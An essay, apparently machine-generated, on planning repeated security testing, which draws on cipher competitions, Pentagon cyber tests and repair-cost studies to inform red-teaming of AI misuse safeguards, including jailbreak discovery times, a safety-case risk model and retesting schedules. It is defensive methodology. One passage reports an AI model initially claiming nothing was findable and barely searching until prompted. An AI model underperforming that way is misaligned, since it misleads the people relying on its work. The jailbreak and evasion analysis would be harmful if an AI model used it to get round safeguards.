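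A block cipher scrambles a short piece of data by applying the same operation, called a round, many times with a secret key. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used block cipher, has 10 rounds with a 128-bit key and 12 or 14 with longer keys. Analysts usually can't break the full cipher, so they remove rounds until they can break what is left, then try to extend the attack one round at a time. The gap between the longest version they can break and the full version gives a rough estimate of the cipher's security margin.

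An attacker can always try keys until one works, which for a 128-bit key takes 2^127 operations on average. Cryptographers count any method that needs fewer operations as an attack, even if nobody could ever carry it out. They can therefore see a cipher weakening long before its users are in danger.

NIST chose AES through a public competition. It announced 15 candidates in August 1998 and cut them to five a year later. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001) lists the attacks on shortened versions of each finalist. The table shows the most rounds of each finalist that anyone had attacked, with a 128-bit key for Rijndael and any key size for the others.

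| Finalist | Rounds attacked | Full rounds ÷ rounds attacked | NIST's view of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| MARS | 11 of 16, 7 of 18 or 5 of 16, depending on how one counts | 1.5 to 3.2 | High |
| RC6 | 15 of 20 | 1.3 | Adequate |
| Rijndael | 7 of 10 | 1.4 | Adequate |
| Serpent | 9 of 32 | 3.6 | High |
| Twofish | 6 of 16 | 2.7 | High |

NIST picked Rijndael, although its margin was one of the smallest. Speed and flexibility also counted, and Nechvatal and colleagues had several reasons to distrust the ratio. A cipher that looks easy to analyse attracts more attacks in a limited period, so it can seem weaker than one that has had little scrutiny. A novel design can seem stronger than it is, because analysts have no earlier attacks to build on. The number of rounds is also debatable, as with MARS. A shortened cipher is a different algorithm, so an attack on nine rounds would not prove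 that ten were unsafe.

Rijndael's security margin has held up well. The seven-round attack known in 2000 required the encryptions of nearly every possible block of data. The known attacks that are much faster than trying every key still reach only seven of the ten rounds, and the one known attack on all ten is at most about four times faster.

In July 2026, an AI model, Claude Mythos Preview, made the best previous attack on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The attacker would still need 2^105 encryptions of chosen data, far more than is practical. The cryptographer Matthew Green calls the gain modest in Cryptography Engineering's *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), and points out that nobody can run the attack to confirm the speed-up. The model found the improvement in about a week, and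 two researchers then spent nearly a month checking it.

In its first runs, the model reported that there was nothing easy to find in the world's most-studied block cipher, and it did little searching. It made progress only after a researcher told it to look for new ideas. When an automated red team finds no weaknesses, that result may likewise reflect its instructions as much as the strength of the defence.

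Counting rounds can also miss a large change in how much computation an attack needs. The best published attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for low-power devices, required 2^86 operations. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found a 13-round attack that runs in under an hour on a desktop computer, though the company is still working out its exact limits. The ratio of full rounds to attacked rounds is 1.8 in both cases, but only the new attack is practical. An estimate of the margin should therefore include the computation each attack needs as well as the number of rounds it breaks.

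### Fewer candidates and closer study

A competition with several rounds also divides testing effort between designs. Analysts look briefly at many candidates, NIST drops the weakest, and the survivors get more attention. *Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard* records that NIST received 28 papers commenting on the original 15 AES candidates. Researchers submitted 37 for the last conference on the five finalists. The number of papers per candidate rose from about two to about seven, although some dealt with speed rather than security.

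NIST used the same approach to find public-key algorithms that could withstand attack by a quantum computer. These algorithms let strangers agree on a secret key or sign a document. *Status Report on the Third Round of the NIST Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization* (Alagic, Apon and colleagues, 2022) gives the timetable.

| Date | Step | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| November 2017 | Submissions close | 82 |
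| December 2017 | First round begins | 69 |
| January 2019 | Second round begins | 26 |
| July 2020 | Third round begins | 15 (7 finalists and 8 alternates) |
| July 2022 | NIST selects algorithms and starts a fourth round | 4 selected, 4 still under study |

If the total outside effort had stayed the same, each candidate would have received 4.6 times as much attention in the third round as in the first. This eliminates weak designs efficiently, since nobody spends months on a scheme that a few days' work would have ruled out. The disadvantage is that the hardest testing comes last, when everyone has already invested in the remaining candidates.

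NIST also asked for side-channel testing much earlier than usual. A side-channel attack recovers a key from physical clues, such as how long a device takes to compute. Alagic and colleagues note that researchers had historically done most of this work in the decades after a cipher became a standard. For this competition, they produced many studies before NIST chose. The candidates were about equally hard to protect, so the results gave NIST little reason to prefer one over another. But the studies let engineers start on countermeasures early, and several finalists had protected implementations before NIST made its choice.

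### Late breaks in Rainbow, SIKE and HAWK

Rainbow was one of only three signature schemes among NIST's finalists when the cryptographer Ward Beullens published an attack on it in February 2022. The attack could recover a key for the smallest proposed version in about a weekend on a laptop. NIST dropped Rainbow that July.

SIKE, a method for agreeing on keys, failed at an even later stage. NIST advanced it to the fourth round in early July 2022, and before the end of the month Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke it in about an hour on a single computer.

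A similar break followed in a second competition, for additional signature schemes. NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures* lists HAWK among the schemes that survived the 18-month second round. Mythos Preview then needed about 60 hours and about $100,000 of computing to find an attack that halved HAWK's effective key length. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2^64 operations to 2^38. Doubling the keys would restore the lost security but reduce HAWK's main attraction, its small size and speed.

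| Scheme | Design public since | Candidate since | Stage reached | Attack published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainbow | 2005 | December 2017 | Third-round finalist | February 2022 |
| SIKE | 2011 | December 2017 | Fourth round | July 2022 |
| HAWK | 2022 | 2023 | Third round | July 2026 |

HAWK's designers withdrew it 17 hours after the attack became public. As qtonicquantum points out, they had known about the attack since June, so they had weeks to check the mathematics.

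At least two of these attacks built on existing mathematics. The SIKE attack uses a theorem from 1997, and Green writes that the HAWK attack extends well-known tools. The weaknesses were there from the start, like the late-discovered failures in Ziegler and colleagues' injury filter. Years of public scrutiny are therefore weak evidence of security unless we know how many people looked and what they tried.

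Late failures were also fairly common. Of the 15 schemes that survived two rounds of the first competition, at least three (Rainbow, SIKE and another signature scheme called GeMSS) later lost much or all of their claimed security. Rainbow and GeMSS relied on similar mathematics, so the three cases are not independent, but a developer should still expect some designs to fail after passing early tests.

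NIST prepared for this by choosing schemes from different mathematical families, so that a single discovery would not break them all. It had decided against naming a backup for AES, partly because other approved ciphers were already available. The public-key schemes were newer and less familiar, and in 2025 NIST selected HQC as a backup to its main method for agreeing on keys.

### The standards in December 2026

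AES remains a standard. In August 2024, NIST published standards based on three of the four winners of its post-quantum competition, and all three are still in force. ML-KEM, based on Kyber, is for agreeing on keys, while ML-DSA, based on Dilithium, and SLH-DSA, based on SPHINCS+, are for signatures. The fourth winner, Falcon, has taken longer. Its draft standard was still forthcoming in mid-2026, according to Cloudflare's *Why we cannot wait for better post-quantum signature algorithms*. HAWK's withdrawal leaves eight candidates in the competition for additional signatures.

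On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. It would beat earlier methods on certain problems, but only on versions much larger than the standards use. MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* describes a review by 21 independent cryptographers, which found that at the standards' sizes the algorithm would take far more computing power than the best known attacks. The algorithm is useful only on versions larger than anyone needs, whereas a reduced-round attack works on a small version and may fail on the full one.

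NIST (2026) responded on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards and wanted organisations to adopt them faster. It is more worried about the algorithms that these standards will replace. Biometric Update's *NIST plans faster phaseout of quantum-vulnerable cryptography* reports that NIST will retire those algorithms earlier than planned but has not yet given new dates. The day before NIST's response, US security agencies had acknowledged that discoveries by AI companies affect the security of cryptography in use today, though they saw no immediate or widespread threat.

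The existing federal deadlines for the most important systems are the end of 2030 for key agreement and the end of 2031 for signatures. Replacing an algorithm takes years because it is built into so many products, so cryptographers have good reason to test one for years before standardising it. A developer that runs a filter on its own servers can replace it in a day, so it has less to gain from waiting.

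### Weakening a learned filter

A cipher has a fixed specification that anyone can study, and its designers can shorten it without changing how each round works. A learned filter has no equivalent of a round. A developer could train a smaller filter or use less data, but the result might have different weak points, much as Chang and colleagues found for language models from separate training runs. The developer would therefore learn little about the full filter by attacking the smaller one.

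Varying a filter's strictness is more promising. Most filters give each exchange a score and block it if the score exceeds a threshold. A red team could set the threshold high enough to let many attacks through, find some that work, and then gradually lower the threshold, without otherwise changing the filter, to see when each attack stops working. If every known attack stops working well before the threshold reaches the product's setting, the filter has some margin against those attacks. If one still works at the strictest setting users would tolerate, tightening the filter won't fix the problem.

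This uses the same idea as the graded configurations Anthropic gave to government testers, but varies one component instead of adding whole layers. No such experiment has yet shown that the margin predicts how long a filter will last. A developer could test this with little effort by recording the margin for each version and comparing it with the time until someone breaks that version.

The margin would have the same biases as the one for ciphers. A team that has spent years rewording requests will find many attacks of that kind and may conclude that a filter is weak against them. A novel filter looks strong because the team has no methods for attacking it yet. Testers should also record how much effort an attack takes, since one that used to need 100,000 queries may later need 100 without getting through at any stricter setting.

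Another advantage AES has over AI safeguards is that it has not changed since NIST adopted it. During the competition, some people asked NIST to add rounds to Rijndael, but NIST declined, partly because a change could have affected the security analysis and would have made the performance tests out of date. Researchers have therefore been testing the same cipher for more than 25 years. Anthropic's filters went through six public versions in about two years, so most of the hours spent testing the early versions provide only indirect evidence about the latest.

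Freezing a filter for years would be unwise when attackers keep finding ways through it, but a developer could keep one component stable while changing others, so that evidence about the stable component accumulates. It could also design its defences to be easy to test. Nechvatal and colleagues note that Rijndael and RC6 were easy to scale down for experiments, while critics complained that MARS was not. HAWK's designers published a deliberately weakened version as a challenge, and the attack on that version runs in a few hours, so anyone can check that the attack works.

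The competition format is easier to copy. A developer with six possible filter designs could spend a day attacking each, drop the worst four, and spend two weeks on each of the remaining two. Cunningham and colleagues did something similar when they replayed old attacks against several candidates before paying for new human testing. The experience with Rainbow and SIKE suggests also reserving some hours to attack the winner after the choice seems settled, and keeping a runner-up usable, preferably one that works on a different principle.

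### Cooperative and adversarial tests of weapons

The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has long tested the computer security of new weapons in stages. Its Department of Defense (2020) guidebook set out six phases:

1. Understand the security requirements and plan the tests.
2. Work out where an attacker could get in.
3. Look for vulnerabilities in cooperation with the developers.
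4. Attack the system as an adversary would while it is still in development.
5. Examine the nearly finished system openly, in realistic conditions.
6. Attack it as a real adversary would, and measure the effect on its missions.

The department calls the fifth phase a cooperative vulnerability and penetration assessment. DOT&E (2014), a memo from the Pentagon's office for operational testing, describes it as an open examination meant to find all significant vulnerabilities. Testers read documents, inspect equipment, interview staff and run automated scans. The adversarial team can also save its limited time by using their findings in place of the reconnaissance a real attacker would have to do.

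The department has since replaced the six phases for tests during development with a repeating cycle of planning, preparing, testing, evaluating and reporting, according to DAU, its university for acquisition staff. The Department of War's *The DoW Cyber Table Top Guide* (2026) follows the current manual, 5000.103, and version 3.1 of the accompanying guidebook. The last two phases remain in operational testing, which checks whether a system is fit for use. OPTEVFOR (2025), the handbook of the Navy's operational test force, still has a cooperative assessment followed by an adversarial one.

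The change makes sense for systems that keep receiving new software, because a test run once in a fixed sequence soon goes out of date. The cooperative and adversarial steps are still worth separating, because the first finds flaws to repair and the second estimates what an attacker could achieve.

### Planning for threats that do not exist yet

A weapon may enter service ten years after its designers start work and stay in use for decades, so tests against today's attackers are not enough. Intelligence analysts therefore write a Validated Online Lifecycle Threat report for each major programme, which covers the capabilities that adversaries are likely to have during the system's life. The newer guidebook for developmental testing also has an appendix on threat assessment, according to an outline from CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre.

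Programmes can also name critical intelligence parameters, which are foreign capabilities that would seriously undermine their system. Analysts watch for these and warn the programme if an adversary gets close to one. This is useful because the programme only has to decide in advance which changes would matter, without having to predict correctly when they will happen.

A red team could use the same method for attacks that need a stronger attacker. For example, it might plan to retest a filter once a freely available model can write a working attack on last year's version, or once the cost of an automated attack falls below $1,000. The team could check these conditions every month with little work.

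AI developers would have to write these projections with less evidence. An adversary's new missile takes years to build and leaves traces that intelligence agencies can observe, whereas someone may develop a new jailbreak in an afternoon. Forecasts of general abilities, such as the length of the disguised messages a model can decode, are probably more reliable than forecasts of particular attacks.

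### Late tests and unrepaired flaws

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the department had started late. In the tests that GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) reviewed, testers playing the adversary took control of major weapon systems relatively easily and mostly undetected. Between 2012 and 2017, testers routinely found flaws that threatened the mission in nearly all systems under development. OODA Loop's *GAO* (2018) describes a case in which two people got into a system within an hour and had full control of it within a day.

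These tests probably understated the problem. Gidman (2018), in *Audit*, quotes GAO's view that they were "limited in scope and sophistication", so the department did not know how many vulnerabilities it had.

Many flaws also remained after testers reported them. In one test, GAO found that the programme had corrected only 1 of the 20 vulnerabilities from an earlier assessment. The testers used the same flaws to take control of the system again. Programme officials said that they had a solution but that the contractor had not put it in place.

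The programme learned little about that system's remaining weaknesses from the second test. A manager can avoid this by requiring the developer to address earlier findings before the adversarial test begins. Someone quickly retests each finding, and the developer either fixes or formally accepts any weakness that is still there. The adversarial team can then spend its time looking for others. If the developer is too busy to repair anything, more testing of the same version is unlikely to help, and the team might do better to study the next version.

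Majumdar and Chavan's assumption that repairs are effective fails in such a case. Tracking the share of reported flaws that developers have fixed is therefore as important for a red team as tracking the number it finds.

Late testing is worse for weapons than for AI safeguards because a flaw in a ship's hardware may require a return to port, and some weapons cannot receive new software quickly.

### How much more late repair costs

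The case for early testing often rests on the belief that a flaw becomes much more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a system. The best-known figures come from Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the aerospace company TRW. In the 1970s, he gathered data from large projects at companies including IBM, GTE and TRW, and compared the cost of correcting errors found in different phases of development. Fixing a requirements error after delivery cost about 100 times as much as fixing it while writing the requirements. On smaller projects, it cost about four to six times as much.

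Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016), in *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, looked for the same delay effect in 171 software projects carried out around the world between 2006 and 2014. They compared the effort developers needed to resolve issues soon after they were introduced with the effort needed when issues were left until a later phase. Late repairs did not take consistently or substantially more effort. Menzies and colleagues believe theirs is the largest study of the question, and conclude that the delay effect is not a general law of software.

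Both results can be right. Boehm's highest ratios come from very large systems and include repairs after delivery, when a company had to send out corrected software and update its documents. Developers today can often change a program and retest it within minutes. The teams in the later study were also trained to record and remove defects systematically, which may have kept late repairs cheap.

The difference between these figures is large enough to reverse a red team's plan. In the earlier example, a 40-hour test has an even chance of finding a flaw that takes 20 hours to repair now. If late repair takes 100 times as long, testing early saves time whenever carry-over is above about 4%. If it takes five times as long, carry-over has to be above 50%. If late repair takes no longer, early testing saves no repair time, and only the harm avoided in the meantime can justify it.

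### Design flaws and ordinary bugs

An ordinary bug, such as a filter that keeps sending text after it should have stopped, usually sits in one place, while a design flaw affects parts that other people have built upon. In a 2001 article with Victor Basili, Boehm argued that good architecture lowers the cost of late repair because it confines most changes to small, separate modules. This suggests that the cost of fixing a mistake depends more on how many parts rely on it than on its age. Neither Boehm's ratios nor the overall result from the 171 projects isolates design flaws well enough to prove this.

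A few flaws that take much more work to repair late could justify early testing, even if delay makes no difference for most flaws. Suppose that nine flaws in ten take the same work to repair early or late, and the tenth takes 100 times as much late. A typical flaw would show no delay effect, but the average late repair would take about 11 times as much work as an early one. In the 40-hour example, the carry-over threshold would then be 29%. Boehm and Basili reported that about 80% of avoidable rework comes from 20% of defects, which is consistent with this pattern.

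AI safeguards seem to have both flaws that can be patched and flaws that require a redesign, since Anthropic patched some of the flaws government testers found but rebuilt its safeguard architecture in response to another. An error in the rules that define harmful content could take similar effort to fix, since a developer may use those rules to train several filters and to grade the red team's results. Early red-team hours are better spent on these shared parts than on bugs that engineers can fix in an afternoon.

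No AI developer has published repair costs in enough detail to estimate the ratio. A developer could easily collect this data by recording when each flaw entered the system, when the red team found it, how many hours the repair took and how many components had to change. After a few dozen repairs, the team could compare early and late repairs, separately for design flaws and ordinary bugs, and use its own figures in place of Boehm's.

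## How institutions plan and use successive rounds

Until developers have their own figures for discovery rates and repair costs, they have to plan their testing from general guidance. UK AISI set out a procedure in February 2025, in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. It has five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, and which attackers they must stop.
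2. List the safeguards, including any whose job is to keep the others working over time.
3. Gather evidence that they are strong enough.
4. Plan regular reassessments.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient.

A red team learns from the first two steps what counts as a success and what to attack. For example, a team testing whether a filter can stop novices can ignore an attack that only a well-funded specialist could carry out.

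For the third step, UK AISI suggests red-teaming the safeguards together or separately, running fixed sets of prompts, and using AI to search for attacks. It wants outsiders to gather some of this evidence or assess the developer's. Some of these methods are easier to repeat than others. A program can rerun fixed prompts on every version, but Google's tests of Gemini showed that old prompts can be misleading. Automated attackers can produce new attacks for each version, but only of the kinds they can generate. A developer could run fixed prompts and automated attacks after every update, and use human red-teamers when a change might allow a new class of attack.

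The last two steps make future testing part of the release decision. A developer that spends its whole budget before launch may have good evidence about the current version but has no credible plan for reassessing it. Developers therefore have to reserve some testing hours before they know what they will use them for.

### From red-team hours to an estimate of misuse

At the final step, someone must still decide how much evidence is enough. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, by Clymer, Weinbaum, Kirk and colleagues, shows how a developer could base that decision on an estimate of misuse. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptably low. The paper considers a hypothetical developer whose assistant could help a novice cause large-scale harm if the safeguards failed.

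Experts on the threat first write a set of harmful requests that represents what an attacker would need to ask. Red-teamers then try to get useful answers to them. For each red-teamer, the developer plots the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent evading safeguards. It adjusts these curves for any safeguards it tested separately and extends them into a smooth trend.

If the developer kept banning its testers' accounts, the testers would have less time to look for jailbreaks. In the main test, the developer therefore leaves the accounts open, tells testers when they would have lost one, and adds a time penalty to their score. A second team works out how large the penalty should be by trying to get new accounts past the identity checks.

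The developer then estimates the expected harm per year as

R = a·D·∫ p(t)·f(t) dt,

where a is the number of serious attempts per year and D is the damage from a successful one. The function f(t) describes how long attackers are willing to spend, and p(t) is their chance of success after time t. Safeguards reduce the harm by slowing attackers down. If someone could make r requests to an unguarded model at a rate of Q per day, the same progress with safeguards takes

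r/Q + E(r)

days, where E(r) is the time spent evading them. The developer compares the resulting harm with what it would expect if it had never released the assistant. The difference is the assistant's "uplift".

Suppose that 50 people a year make a serious attempt, and that the time they are willing to spend follows an exponential distribution with an average of 30 working days. Anyone who gets 60 requests answered has a 10% chance of success, and nobody succeeds with fewer. An unguarded assistant would answer two useful requests a day, so the work would take 30 days. Without any assistant it would take 120. (These numbers are invented, except that the table uses seven hours as the time to find a jailbreak, which is roughly what UK AISI's expert needed against the stronger of two systems.)

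| Situation | Working days needed | Expected successes per year | Increase over no assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 120 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 1.84 | 1.75 |
| One seven-hour jailbreak works throughout | 30.9 | 1.79 | 1.69 |
| The attacker needs a new seven-hour jailbreak every day | 56.3 | 0.77 | 0.68 |

If a jailbreak keeps working, finding it adds less than a day to an attacker's month of work, so the safeguards barely reduce the risk. If daily patching forces the attacker to find a new jailbreak each day, the expected number of successes falls by more than half. The benefit would be smaller if attackers could get each day's jailbreak from someone else. Clymer and colleagues therefore let their red team search the internet and buy jailbreaks on black markets, within a novice's budget.

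### Setting a target and a stopping point

A manager can also use this model in reverse to set a target for the next round. If the developer accepts at most 0.2 extra successes a year, attackers in the example must need at least 85 days, including 55 spent evading safeguards. Spread over 30 jailbreaks, those 55 days come to about 15 hours each, roughly twice the present figure.

The red team can use the target to decide when to stop. If discovery times follow the exponential pattern, 45 hours without a jailbreak would show with 95% confidence that the average is above 15 hours. If the team finds one jailbreak in that time, it could continue to 71 hours and pass the filter if it finds no more. Allowing this extension raises the risk of passing a filter whose true average is exactly 15 hours from 5% to about 8%, so the manager should settle the rule before testing starts. Three jailbreaks in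 the first ten hours would be a good reason to stop early and begin repairs, because a filter with a 15-hour average would do that badly only about 3% of the time.

Red-teaming supplies only one of the model's inputs, the evasion time. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the attackers' patience and their chance of success without AI. They also use capability test results to judge how much help an AI model without safeguards would give. The evasion time itself depends on whether the experts chose representative requests and how much they allow for illegal tactics that testers can't use. Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters.

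In the example, the target depends less on these judgements than the risk estimate does. Doubling the number of attempts doubles the expected successes but raises the target only from 15 hours to 18. Raising the attackers' average patience from 30 days to 45 gives a target of 18.5 hours. The model may therefore be more useful for deciding how hard to test than for predicting how many attacks to expect.

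The money spent on a test matters as well as the time. Clymer and colleagues define a novice as someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. If the unsuccessful searches in FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) stopped at about $14,200, that is less than half of what the best-funded novice could spend.

This kind of safety case is hard to make for harms that take only a few requests or a few days, because the developer would have too little time to respond. UK AISI presents it as one option among several. A developer could instead argue that its model is too weak to help much even without safeguards, or work on making society less vulnerable to the attack.

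### When to start another round

UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* suggests testing whenever risk may have risen enough to matter, such as when a model overtakes the previous state of the art, when a released system changes significantly (for example, by gaining access to web search), or when there is an outside development (for example, a new way round safeguards). The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gives similar advice about cyber misuse in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). It recommends that developers update their picture of likely attackers as they receive new threat intelligence, capability assessments, security research and incident reports.

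The earlier experiments suggest a different first test for each trigger.

| Trigger | What may have changed | First test |
|---|---|---|
| Changed model | Old protection may have gone, and new abilities may help attackers | Old attacks and fresh automated ones |
| Changed safeguard | Different attacks may now work best | A broad sample of known attacks, then people who study the new design |
| New public attack | Anyone can copy it | The attack itself and variations on it |
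| Elapsed time | Attackers may have improved unnoticed | A short open-ended search |

A developer may also need a new round of red-teaming when it offers an unchanged model in a new way. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published by the research organisation GovAI, recommends reporting on safeguards separately for each major deployment, because the same model may be protected differently on different platforms.

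Few of these changes justify weeks of expert work straight away. UK AISI describes three tiers of testing, in which a worrying result at one tier leads to the next. Light automated tests take a few days to run, or one to two weeks including checks and reporting. Standard tests take another one to two weeks and add some expert work, including new attack strategies. The most intensive tests can take several weeks. The institute calls the tiers an ideal it is still working towards, and does not yet know how often a light test will miss what a deeper one would catch. With Gemma 3, for example, a light round that only replayed old attacks would have ended the testing too soon.

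Some changes will go unnoticed, so a plan also needs a time limit. Suppose that attacks which no other trigger catches appear at a rate of ρ per month, and that each does harm equivalent to h hours of work per month until the next round. If a round takes c hours and finds all of them, testing every T months costs an average of

c/T + ρhT/2

hours per month, because each attack is open for half the interval on average. The cost is lowest when T = √(2c/(ρh)). With rounds of 40 hours, one unnoticed attack every ten months and harm of 200 hours per month, the best interval is two months. If better monitoring caught three-quarters of these attacks, it would be four months.

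For catastrophic harms, planning rounds around a deadline is safer than planning them around an average. Clymer and colleagues simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly defeats every safeguard. The risk rises gradually because an attack takes a long time to prepare, and with their example settings it passes the threshold after three months. They give the developer one month, a figure they call arbitrary, to improve the safeguards or restrict access. This leaves two months to discover the problem, so periodic rounds would have to start less than two months apart to leave time for testing.

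Even that could be too slow, since the simulation assumes that the jailbreak does not attract more attackers. Clymer and colleagues prefer continuous testing, such as a bug bounty, because it is hard to predict how safeguards will weaken between rounds.

### Open-ended exploration and guided testing

UK AISI's procedure starts from a stated requirement, which is difficult to write for a new product whose possible harms nobody has explored. Microsoft's *Planning red teaming for large language models (LLMs) and their applications* recommends starting with open-ended testing. Red-teamers look for any kind of problem, and the organisers turn the findings into a list of harms with definitions and examples. In later rounds, red-teamers test for the listed harms, test the fixes, and add any new harms they find. The organisers prioritise harms partly by severity and where they are likely to occur.

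Microsoft advises managers to consider giving testers different harms in each round, to bring in new perspectives and keep people creative. Testers then need time to learn their new assignments. If that takes 10 hours of a 40-hour round, switching everyone takes up a quarter of the testing time. Switching half the team would take up less and leave someone on each harm who knows what testers tried in the previous round.

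The guide also suggests that testers share a spreadsheet to pick up ideas and avoid duplicating work. This makes sense for finding flaws to repair, but it could be a mistake when measuring discovery time, because one tester's success would shorten everyone else's search.

Bullwinkel and colleagues draw on more than 80 operations by Microsoft's red team. Developers of the company's Phi-3 models alternated testing and repair until the models resisted a wide range of attacks. A repair can introduce new risks, so the researchers think repeated rounds of attack and defence may make a system harder to attack than a single round would. They recommend choosing targets by starting from a possible harm and working back to the ways an attacker could cause it. They also recommend trying simple techniques before sophisticated ones, because real attackers usually do.

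### Pressure to find something new

Managers do not always want thorough testing of known attacks. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people who worked in or close to red-teaming in China, including company employees, outside contractors and university researchers. They recruited participants through social networks and referrals, and more than half of the participants had less than a year's experience.

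One participant in Ren and colleagues' study, an outside expert who had tested a government chatbot, said a manager told the team to use its imagination. The manager assumed that engineers would already have fixed any attack described online. Ren and colleagues conclude that organisations often push red-teamers to look for new attacks rather than test known weaknesses thoroughly. Their evidence comes mainly from this one participant, so it shows that the pressure exists but not how common it is.

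Other participants described the opposite problem, that testing was too narrow. One was limited to testing a social media bot against an assigned list of keywords. Another thought that red-teamers became less creative when they knew how the developers had trained a model, because they looked for flaws where the developers expected them. This can happen even when nobody has told a team to avoid old attacks.

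The interviews also show why a stopping point should be in writing. Eleven participants said red-teaming began only after the software had been built, when a serious finding could delay its release. One recalled a boss hinting on the fifth day of a test that the defenders ought to win. Another said leaders ordered the team to halt its attacks after the team exposed a design flaw in a weather-prediction system. A manager who has already agreed to 45 hours of testing will find it harder to cut a round short over inconvenient results.

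Clymer and colleagues try to avoid such pressure by paying contractors a bonus for raising the estimated risk and using only contractors who own no shares in the developer. An old attack that still works earns as much as a new one that does the same damage. This is a good rule for measuring a defence because real attackers will use whatever works. If a manager forbids published attacks, the test will overstate how long real attackers need to find one that works. The system that was broken in 10 minutes with a public jailbreak might have taken hours to break under such a ban.

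### Rechecking old repairs

A regression test reruns an old attack after a developer has repaired the flaw it used, to check that the repair still works. This tests retention, the assumption that updates do not reopen old flaws. Engineers often have not fixed every published attack, so these tests are useful, although the manager in the interview study would have seen little point in them. Pentagon testers took control of a weapon system through flaws listed in an earlier report, and the WebKit flaw came back three years after its repair.

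Regression tests, which a program can run, are worthwhile even if nearly all repairs last. If a developer has made 100 repairs and each has an independent 1% chance of failing at the next update, there is a 63% chance that at least one will fail.

The team needs good records to repeat its attacks in later rounds. Microsoft suggests recording the date, the input, the output and an identifier for reproducing the result. For a safeguard with several parts, it would also help to record the version of each part and which one failed. When retesting after a repair, the team should include several variations of each attack, since the repair may have blocked only the original wording.

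People should step in when an old attack works again or a variation gets through, because either may mean that the defence is open to a whole class of attacks. Otherwise their time is better spent on new attacks. A developer that runs both old and new attacks, as OpenAI did for GPT-6 Astra, should report the two sets of results separately.

### How much of this advice has been tested

UK AISI and Microsoft base their advice largely on experience. The Frontier Model Forum describes what its members do or are considering. These accounts are evidence that the methods are practical, but they do not show that one way of planning rounds finds more flaws than another.

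| Practice | Who recommends it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated attack and repair | Bullwinkel and colleagues | Models improved in experiments with 4 and 20 rounds, though some new attacks still worked |
| Retesting after a system changes | UK AISI | Gemma 3 was easier to attack than Gemma 2 |
| Switching testers between rounds | Microsoft | Contractors in the injury-filter project repeated one trick, but nobody tested whether switching them would have helped |
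| Continued testing of known harms | Microsoft | Old flaws have survived or returned in weapons and browsers |
| Converting evasion time into expected misuse | Clymer and colleagues | A simulation with example settings, without data on real attackers |

Much of the guidance is also provisional. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) appeared as a second draft for public comment, and UK AISI expects to revise its principles as the field develops. The Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists several reports from 2026, but the only one with red-teaming in its title dates from October 2023. The Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) recommends monitoring how well safeguards work after release, including trends in the sophistication of attacks. This monitoring could help a developer decide when to retest, but the report gives no threshold for starting a new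 round.

Developers could test some of these practices during their ordinary work. For example, a manager could randomly choose half the testers to switch assignments and compare how many new attack classes they find per hour with the number found by those who stay, counting the time spent learning new assignments. One round would probably produce too few discoveries to show whether switching helps, but several developers could pool their results.
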